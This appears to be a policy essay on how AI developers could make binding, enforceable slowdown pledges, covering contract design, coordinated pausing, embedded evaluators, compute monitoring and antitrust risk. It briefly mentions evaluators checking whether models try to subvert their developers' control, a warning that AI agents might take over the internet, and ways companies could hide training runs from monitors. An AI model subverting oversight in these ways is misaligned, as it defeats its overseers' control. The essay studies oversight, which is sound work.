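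The case against it depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. Suppose they are three months behind and keep going at the same speed. If everyone else stops, the Chinese developers catch up in three months. If everyone else goes at half speed, catching up takes six months, but the signatories make three months' worth of progress in that time, so they again gain only three months for safety work. However much the signatories slow down, the extra time they get before losing the lead equals the lead they started with.

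By the estimates in the table, that is between three and ten months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that before Kimi K3 appeared in July, American estimates had put China six to 12 months behind, and only the top of that range reaches a year. By this simple arithmetic, a pledge without China can't provide the extra time Amodei wants unless the gap grows.

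The gap might grow. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient, and that their main task is not to waste that lead. According to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one) could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. The arithmetic also ignores that developers who rely on distillation would slow down somewhat if the leaders did. The leaders' unreleased models may be further ahead than their public ones.

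Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would involve, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. A pledge among democracies could continue after the gap had closed if a brief Chinese lead would do little harm, but would have to end well before then if such a lead would be a disaster.

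Other critics worry more about who causes the catastrophe than about who leads. MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, argues that if the leading country stops alone, the second-place country will catch up and continue. Researchers could also move to countries outside the agreement, it says, and less careful companies there could undercut those inside. MIRI considers the United States, China, and countries that control parts of the chip supply, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, essential to its proposal, but does not require every country to join. It relies on the essential countries to keep advanced chips away from the rest. PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty, which on a literal reading would give 193 governments a veto, but it also says that individual countries should act now.

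MIRI's plan can work without everyone joining because its members would control exports that outsiders need. AI companies can't impose export controls, so they need more of the important developers to sign their pledge, or they have to settle for less time.

A contract could have two stages. In the first, the American developers would accept a modest slowdown once four of the five had signed, risking only part of their lead. In the second, a stricter limit would apply to everyone once an agreed number of Chinese developers had joined. The second threshold would need care because the Chinese developers' decisions may not be independent. If none of them would sign without Beijing's approval, the Chinese government could veto the second stage even if the contract required only two of four Chinese companies to sign.

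## What would make an activated pledge binding

After a pledge activates, developers would have to keep it for months, and each could gain by breaking it. To bind them, the pledge must be worded precisely enough for outsiders to recognize a breach, and somebody must have the power to act on one.

### What the text has to settle

Suppose the signatories adopt a waiting period like the one Amodei proposed in November. Each promises not to use a new frontier model to help build a more capable one until 60 days after the new model's training ends. A company could get around this hypothetical pledge, even though it sounds precise. It could declare training finished early and keep improving the model during the wait, calling the work fine-tuning. It could also let the model write training data for its successor and argue that only its engineers were building the successor.

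A drafter can close these gaps by listing the banned uses and measuring time from a recorded event, such as the day the company saves the final version of the model. A broader promise to "take adequate time" over safety has fewer loopholes, but nobody could say when a company had broken it.

The duty can begin at activation or after a later event, such as a failed safety test. The pledge also needs a rule for work already under way. If it covered only models whose training began after activation, every signatory would have a reason to start a large training run just before the closing date.

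The pledge can end on a fixed date or when developers meet a safety standard. A fixed date is simple but may come while the danger remains, and a standard requires somebody to judge whether developers have met it. A pledge with no stated end is risky, because American courts often let a party end such a contract after reasonable notice. The signatories are badly placed to judge disputes, since each would like lenient rulings for itself and strict ones for its rivals.

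### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from GovAI, worked through many of these choices. Under their scheme, one company's discovery of a dangerous model makes every participating company pause. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
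2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers receive notice and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably under a third party's supervision.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the test it failed.

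A pledge of this kind could activate without slowing anyone down, because a pause begins only when a model fails. If there were a 20 percent chance each year of a three-month pause (invented figures), the average delay would be about 18 days a year. A developer would therefore give up less by signing than by accepting a permanent speed limit. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

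Alaga and Schuett don't specify which results count as a failure, or how alike two models must be for a pause to cover both. Companies would negotiate hardest over these two definitions, because together they determine how often everyone has to pause.

The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause. Under voluntary pausing, developers publish their test results and face public pressure. Under a pausing agreement, they sign one contract, monitor each other, pay penalties for breaches and take disputes to an independent arbitrator. With a mutual auditor, each developer signs its own contract with the same outside organization, which runs the tests, notifies everyone of a failure and decides when work can resume. Under a legal requirement, a regulator makes the final decisions and can fine companies.

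Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor particularly promising, as a compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. But they warn that companies may hesitate to give one organization a power that could cost them billions of dollars. If developers used several auditors instead, a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause in order to catch up.

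### From a statement to a statute

A company's own policy is a fifth possibility, slightly stronger than a public statement. The forms run from weakest to strongest:

| Form | Example | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | White House accord | Nobody directly | The company |
| Company policy | Anthropic's scaling policy | Mainly the company itself | The company |
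| Separate contracts with a shared auditor | None yet | The auditor | The company and the auditor |
| One contract among all signatories | None yet | Any signatory | The signatories together |
| Statute | No federal law yet | Regulators and courts | The legislature |

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls the White House accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message to the companies: press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. The accord still had some effect, because OpenAI later cited it when letting outside evaluators in.

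Separate contracts between each developer and the auditor may carry less antitrust risk than a single agreement among rivals. They can still include a threshold, with each contract taking effect only when enough other developers have signed matching ones. They would be hard to enforce, however, because the auditor would lose almost nothing if a developer broke its contract and could therefore claim little in damages. The contracts should therefore give the other developers a right to sue as well, although that would make the arrangement look more like an agreement among rivals.

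An existing industry body could also act as the hub. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could require its members to commit to pausing. A company that valued its lead over competitors more than its membership could resign.

### Consumer law and public promises

American law gives some force to promises that a company never put in a contract. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive statements that are likely to affect consumers' decisions, and it has long used this power against companies that broke their privacy policies. A developer that advertised its safety pledge while secretly breaking it would risk similar action.

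Consumer law is much less useful against a company that changes its mind openly, as Anthropic did in February when it announced that it was dropping its commitment to pause. A promise is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it. A regulator would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, who may choose a chatbot without knowing how fast its developer trains new models.

State law can reach further. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that false advertising law could apply to Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. California's SB 53 applies more directly because it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company wrote a pledge into its framework, the state's attorney general could enforce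 it.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in less than seven minutes at its November revenue rate. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

### Making the promise a contract

In the United States and England, a promise generally becomes a contract only if each side gives something in exchange (called "consideration"). An assurance contract easily meets this test because each developer promises to slow down in exchange for the others' promises. The promise can be conditional, but a court may not count it as a promise at all if the company is free to decide whether to perform. Anthropic's June sentence about what it "would" expect to do is therefore a poor model for a contract.

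A signature given before the threshold is reached may legally be only an offer, which a company can usually withdraw until the others accept it. A refund bonus can help prevent withdrawals if the funder promises to pay it should the pledge fail, and each signatory promises in exchange not to withdraw before the closing date. The bonus would then be legal consideration for the signatory's promise, as well as a reason to sign.

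### What a breach could cost

If a company broke the pledge, the others would struggle to prove how much they had lost. Contracts often solve this problem by fixing the damages in advance. American courts enforce such a sum if it is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it, but not if it is a punishment. English courts have been more flexible since a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, and ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in performance.

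This rule limits how well a contract can deter cheating. In the five-developer example, a company gains $10 billion inside an active pledge and $40 billion outside it. Suppose that by cheating in secret it can get the outsider's gain, and that it keeps the profits even if the others find out. Cheating is then worth an extra $30 billion, so damages will deter it only if:

*damages × chance of detection ≥ $30 billion*

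With a 50 percent chance of detection, the damages must be at least $60 billion. If all of the cheat's extra profit came from its rivals' customers, the rivals would have lost about $30 billion, and an American court might well treat the other $30 billion as punishment. With a 90 percent chance of detection, about $33 billion would be enough, much closer to the rivals' loss. Better monitoring therefore deters cheating both by making it more likely to be caught and by bringing the necessary damages closer to what a court will enforce.

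The public's losses would be hard to include in the damages, because the public is not a party to the contract. A company might also decide that breaking its pledge is worth paying the damages. Alaga and Schuett raise this problem and note that many legal systems make it difficult to force a party to perform instead of paying. But they expect that paying would severely harm the company's reputation.

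Requiring deposits would make payment more certain, since an escrow agent could release the money as soon as an arbitrator found a breach. Deposits would not reliably avoid the rule against penalties, because courts can also refuse to enforce the forfeiture of an excessive deposit.

### Orders and arbitrators

An American court can order a party to keep its promise if money would be an inadequate remedy. The signatories would have a good argument that money would be inadequate, since nobody could compensate them for a catastrophe. But judges dislike supervising complicated work for months. They would be much more willing to forbid a training run above a stated size than to order a company to develop AI carefully, which is another reason for the pledge to ban specific acts.

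An activated pledge also needs someone willing to sue to enforce it. If every signatory came to regret the pledge, they could all ignore each other's breaches. To guard against this, the contract could give the funder or a safety nonprofit its own right to enforce the terms.

Arbitration would let the signatories choose judges who understand AI, and would keep trade secrets out of open court. It would be especially useful if Chinese developers joined. The United States and China have no general treaty for enforcing each other's court judgments, but both belong to the 1958 New York Convention, which requires its members to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. The contract should require the arbitrators to publish whether a breach occurred, because a secret ruling would not damage the reputation of a company that broke its pledge.

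### Directors and shareholders

Shareholders might sue directors who approved a pledge that cost the company billions of dollars. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, courts usually defer to directors who were well informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. They would probably defer to a board that studied the risks and concluded that a joint slowdown protected the company's long-term value. The board of an ordinary company would have a weaker defense if it said it was giving up shareholders' money purely to benefit humanity.

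Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business. Directors of this type of company must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Their boards therefore have more freedom to sign a pledge than Meta's or Alphabet's. They are also free to refuse, since they can balance these interests without signing.

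Shareholders could also help enforce a pledge. If a listed company told investors it was complying when it wasn't, and its shares fell once the truth came out, it could face a securities fraud suit. Courts often dismiss suits over vague or aspirational statements, so here too a precise pledge would be easier to enforce.

### What evaluators could confirm

Contracts and courts are useful only if someone notices a breach. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September are meant to catch breaches. Amodei also wants them to report incidents and examine how companies train their models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

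Testing a model only just before release would miss most breaches of a pledge about training. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most serious risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before its public release. Apollo cites the Hugging Face break-in as a problem that began too early in development for a final test to catch.

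Evaluators with the same access as employees could check most of the hypothetical 60-day pledge. They could see when training ended, search the logs for earlier uses of the model, and ask engineers what they had used it for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. A signatory could make such a claim every month, for example that no model still in its waiting period had been used to develop a successor.

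Evaluators would find it much harder to show that nothing was happening elsewhere. A company could train a model in a rented data center that they didn't know about, or through an affiliate. Whistleblowers could help, and Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers set up a program for employees to report violations to a trusted outsider. Evaluators also can't guarantee that a model is safe, so a pledge that ends when a model is "safe" would rest on their judgment, whatever access they had.

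### How far the promises have gone

About a month after its promise, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also says evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

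OpenAI took about two months and granted less. On November 16 it announced agreements with four organizations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes as a pilot:

- Apollo Research agreed to send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
- METR would look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results.
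- Transluce, a research group, would spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would examine training mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships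 over time.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. By early December the dispute had grown. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo's head of research said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

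These terms might be enough for research on a particular model, but they would not let an evaluator confirm that a whole company was keeping a pledge, because an evaluator who sees one training run can't rule out a breach in another. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can reveal that OpenAI refused. An assurance contract would have to give evaluators access to every relevant project and an unconditional right to tell the other signatories whether a breach had occurred, though the company could still redact the technical details.

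The dispute also shows that a promise is hard to enforce when its terms are undefined. Altman never specified what "employee-like" access included, and nobody has the authority to rule on whether OpenAI has provided it.

METR now works with both companies, which makes it the nearest thing to Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor. But neither company has announced that it would have to pause because of what METR finds at the other.

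### Counting chips

Monitoring computing power could reveal projects that a company hides from its evaluators. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and a training run uses 40 percent of that capacity. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53, would then occupy 100,000 chips for about 29 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips would draw 140 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use. An inspector who compared chip purchases, electricity use and the company's records would have a good chance of noticing that much missing capacity.

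A big developer could hide a run a tenth as large far more easily, since it would need only 10,000 chips for the same period. Electricity use also doesn't reveal what the chips are doing. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge amounts of text, so the work can look much like serving customers. This would make AI Futures Project's option of reserving 70 percent of computing power for customers hard to verify from outside.

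Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a more exact check in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep enough records to prove how training had produced it. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly assemble a large stock. Companies could agree to parts of this by contract, but they would need help from chipmakers and probably governments. Chip monitoring would still miss new methods that get better results from the same computing power.

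### The case for a law

Even a perfectly enforced contract binds only the companies that sign it. A federal law could cover Meta whether or not Zuckerberg wanted to slow down, and no American developer could free ride by staying out. The government could also demand documents and set fines that don't depend on anyone's loss. Alaga and Schuett argue that democratic institutions should be involved if AI seriously threatens public safety, and Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

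Amodei set out five principles for such a law in November. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI, and pace frontier development more generally. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

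Anthropic's 14-day wait is an early, voluntary version of the proposed speed limit, and the company may lengthen it, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have so far met with little enthusiasm outside the company.

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Congress had three major proposals before it in early December, none of which had become law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. All three would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also make developers get approval before releasing an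 advanced model. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a pacing pledge because it would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

The main argument for contracts is that they could take effect sooner than legislation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply before the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed the bill immediately. In September, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, that is, between March and September 2027.

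A contract would also take time, since OpenAI needed about two months just to agree on pilot terms with four friendly evaluators. But companies could start with a narrow pledge, such as the 60-day wait, that would expire when a law imposed a similar duty. A short-term contract would make it harder for signatories to argue that their pledge had made legislation unnecessary. However, if antitrust law requires developers to get an exemption from Congress before they sign, a contract could lose its speed advantage over legislation.

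## Whether competing developers may lawfully sign

Antitrust law (called competition law in Europe) forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less. Developers that promise each other to build AI more slowly are agreeing to compete less, even if their aim is to prevent a catastrophe. The legal risk is greatest for a joint pause and much smaller for a promise to share safety findings.

### Limits on output

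Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, outlaws every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts ban only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output usually fall into this group.

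If every carmaker agreed to launch no new models for a year, buyers would have less choice, and carmakers could charge more for old models because no rival would offer anything better. Felstead points out that a joint AI pause has the same form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output per se because they are so likely to harm competition.

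The same case suggests how developers might avoid the per se rule. The Court applied the rule of reason to a cap on televised college football games because sports teams can't compete without agreeing on some rules, though the NCAA still lost. Courts may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of agreement, according to Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. A pause to prevent a catastrophe would be unusual. But the comparison with sports is weak, because AI companies already compete without agreeing on a pace.

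Enforcers have also treated slower innovation as a harm in itself. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so no court ruled on the theory. AI developers would say they were slowing down to protect the public, not at its expense as the carmakers had, but that difference wouldn't matter under the per se rule.

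### Why a safety defense may fail

Safety might not be a defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not argue that competition in their profession was too dangerous.

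Antitrust specialists disagree about how much cooperation this allows. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous opinions from a panel of experts. One said the engineers' case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Another thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation.

Developers could try to argue that safety benefits competition. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, so a company gets little reward for being careful. A common test would give customers better information and let companies compete on safety. The Supreme Court was open to a similar argument in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), which concerned limits on dentists' advertising claims that patients would struggle to check.

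That argument supports a testing pledge better than a pause. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. But the second reason could also count against the developers, since a court that looks only at competition may ignore benefits to people outside the market.

### The pledge as evidence

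To prove a violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a plaintiff must show that the companies made an agreement. A developer that pauses independently does not violate it, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that similar behavior by rivals is not enough alone to show a conspiracy.

An assurance contract would leave no doubt that the developers had made an agreement. Felstead argues that the features that make a pause effective (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection) also establish the existence and terms of an agreement among competitors. Prosecutors often have to reconstruct a cartel from phone records and informants, but here they would have a signed text, a list of members and an auditor's reports.

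Felstead ranks the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme by antitrust risk. Voluntary pausing raises little concern, and a legally required pause raises none. A contract among developers carries a considerable risk of being held per se illegal. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, especially if the auditor applies objective tests with no discretion, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

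An older conditional promise in OpenAI's charter illustrates the distinction. OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most valuable work) before OpenAI does. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to agree to the assistance. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, therefore thinks the clause could raise antitrust problems if OpenAI acted on it.

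Even the public statements of September 2026 led to a lawsuit. Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

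The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's call for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's remark that OpenAI need not wait for one as evidence of intent. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, which *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) also reported.

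No court appears to have ruled by early December. The companies can answer that "Dario is right" is an opinion, and that nobody agreed on how much to slow down or when. The statements are too vague to work as a pledge, but that vagueness helps the companies in court. An assurance contract would specify the amount and timing of the slowdown, giving plaintiffs details they now lack.

### What a lawsuit could cost

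Customers who win an antitrust case collect three times their losses. In a hypothetical case, 20 million Americans each pay $240 a year for an AI service, and a court finds that a joint slowdown made a year's subscription worth 5 percent less. Each customer loses $12, for a total of $240 million, so the damages are $720 million. Each defendant can be liable for the whole amount. State attorneys general can also sue, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, which carry prison terms of up to ten years for individuals.

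In the earlier example, where each developer gains $10 billion from an active pledge, $720 million would not change the decision. Executives may care more about the criminal risk, even if it is small. Either way, most of the legal risk arises after the pledge activates, when customers could first claim losses. It therefore reduces the joint gain, and a refund bonus can't make up for that reduction.

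### Signing before activation

The law is unclear on whether a conditional signature already counts as an agreement. Suppose two of five developers have signed a pledge that needs four signatures. Neither has slowed down or has any duty to, and in contract law each signature may be only an offer. But both have approved the same plan. According to a Justice Department manual that Felstead quotes, in a criminal Sherman Act case "the agreement itself is what constitutes the offense", so prosecutors don't have to show that anyone carried it out.

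Felstead doesn't discuss conditional signatures. Outside antitrust, some federal appeals courts have found that a conditional plan was a conspiracy when its participants expected the condition to be met. By that reasoning, the signers of a pledge one signature short of its threshold would face more legal risk than the signers of a pledge that nobody expected to succeed.

A company that signs alone has no agreement with anyone, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company merely for inviting a rival to collude. In 2010 it accused U-Haul of inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a conference call with investors, and U-Haul settled.

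The drafters could reduce the risk by adding a second condition, so that the pledge activates only once enough developers have signed and the government has given legal protection. Companies often sign merger agreements that take effect only after antitrust clearance. With the extra condition, no developer would slow down under the pledge without permission, and the companies would have a good answer to a charge of secret collusion, though the condition would not prove that signing was lawful. It would also delay the pledge until the government acted.

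### Organizers and outside money

A joint pledge would still be an agreement among the developers if a third party organized it. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a theater operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients and asking each to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had spoken to each other, because each knew the plan involved the others and went along with it.

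A case from the toy industry is an even closer parallel. In the 1990s Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. They were reluctant, and agreed only when assured that their competitors would do the same. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had an agreement among themselves, even though the retailer had arranged it. An organizer that collects conditional promises from AI developers would be acting much as Toys "R" Us did, though for a better reason, and might also be liable.

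A neutral organizer can still help by limiting communication between the companies. It can draft the text, collect signatures and receive audit results without any developer learning a rival's release dates or prices. Sealed signatures would limit communication further, but the secrecy might make the arrangement look worse to an investigator.

The legal effect of a refund bonus from an outsider is also uncertain, and Felstead doesn't address it. The nearest comparison may be *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), in which the Supreme Court allowed challenges to payments that brand-name drug makers give rivals to delay cheaper versions. The Court worried that such a payment shares monopoly profits between the companies. A philanthropist has no such profits to share, and would pay the bonus only if the pledge failed and nobody slowed down. A bonus paid when the pledge succeeded would look more like a payment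 for delay.

But the bonus doesn't make the pledge any more lawful. If signatories promise not to withdraw in exchange for the bonus, they take on a duty before the pledge activates, which makes it harder to argue that they haven't yet agreed to anything. The deposit scheme would be riskier still, because rivals would collect money from a company that refused to join them.

### Pausing, testing and sharing

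Developers can lower the legal risk by choosing a less restrictive pledge.

| Pledge | What each developer gives up | Likely treatment in the US | What would add risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share safety findings | Some secrecy | Rule of reason | Revealing prices, product plans or release dates |
| Test before release | Freedom to release an untested model | Probably rule of reason, if each company decides what to do about the results | A joint ban on release, or tests that favor one company |
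| Pause development | Freedom to build a better model | Possibly illegal per se | Firm commitments and penalties |

Felstead expects that most joint testing and sharing of incident reports would survive a legal challenge, but thinks companies may avoid both anyway because of the uncertainty. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones, and Felstead suggests fear of regulators may have been one reason.

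One of the Chamber's experts warned that joint safety standards have a history of abuse. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential code. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the steel conduit makers antitrust immunity. An AI developer could similarly push for a test that its own model passes easily.

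The hypothetical 60-day wait would fall between a commitment to test and a commitment to pause. It would not stop anyone from selling or training models, but a court could see it as an agreement to improve products more slowly.

### Getting permission

The mildest remedy is guidance from the antitrust agencies. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for low-risk projects. One zone covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts remained outside the collaboration. With five equal developers, it could therefore have covered joint research by two of them, but not by the four that a typical pledge would need. The other main zone required the participants to have a combined market share of 20 percent or less.

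The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing them, and the agencies later opened a joint inquiry into replacements. Several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work, according to Felstead. The agencies were still preparing an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have published one by early December.

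A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on a specific plan. The department can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. Most of the experts in the Chamber's November panel opposed an exemption, but many would welcome guidance or letters of this kind. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than one would think from the debate over a waiver.

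Guidance and letters describe only what the agencies intend to do. They do not stop customers or states from suing, and a new administration can take a different position.

Amodei asked in September for government mediation, or at least "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver for conversations would let companies discuss a pledge but not necessarily carry it out. Mediation wouldn't protect them either unless it rested on legal authority. In 1940 oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to prop up gasoline prices, but the Supreme Court replied that officials could not grant an immunity that Congress had not authorized.

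Congress has authorized some exceptions to antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement approved for national defense. The federal government used section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A president who considered uncontrolled AI a threat to national security could try to use it for a safety pledge without a new law.

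States can also shield companies from federal antitrust law by clearly replacing competition with their own policy and actively supervising how companies carry it out. The state lawmakers who called for a joint framework in September have not offered this, and one state probably could not protect a nationwide slowdown.

Congress could also amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason. The act lets companies that notify the government limit damages to actual losses instead of triple that amount. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead proposes an exception to that exclusion for pauses with a specific safety trigger, a time limit and a transparent process that outsiders can review.

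A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute, modeled on a 2015 law about cybersecurity threats, would instead exempt exchanges of "information or assistance" about frontier model risks. This would clearly help a pledge to share findings, but it is much less clear whether stopping work counts as "assistance".

The safest route is a statute that requires the slowdown, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Developers may also lobby for one together, since American courts protect joint petitions to the government, and the plaintiffs in *Buist* say they don't object to such lobbying. An assurance contract could use this protection by having each developer promise to endorse a particular bill once enough rivals had promised the same. None would have to slow down until the bill passed.

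| Route | Who must act | Protection against private suits | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | None | In preparation |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | None | Open to any company that asks |
| Defense Production Act | President | A defense in court | Possible under existing law |
| Exemption or amended research law | Congress | Full or partial | Not passed |
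| Mandatory slowdown | Congress | Full | Not passed |

The politics are unfavorable to an antitrust exemption. AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC Chair Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

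### Europe

An American exemption would not protect developers in the European Union, whose treaty bans agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $8 billion for Anthropic at its November revenue rate.

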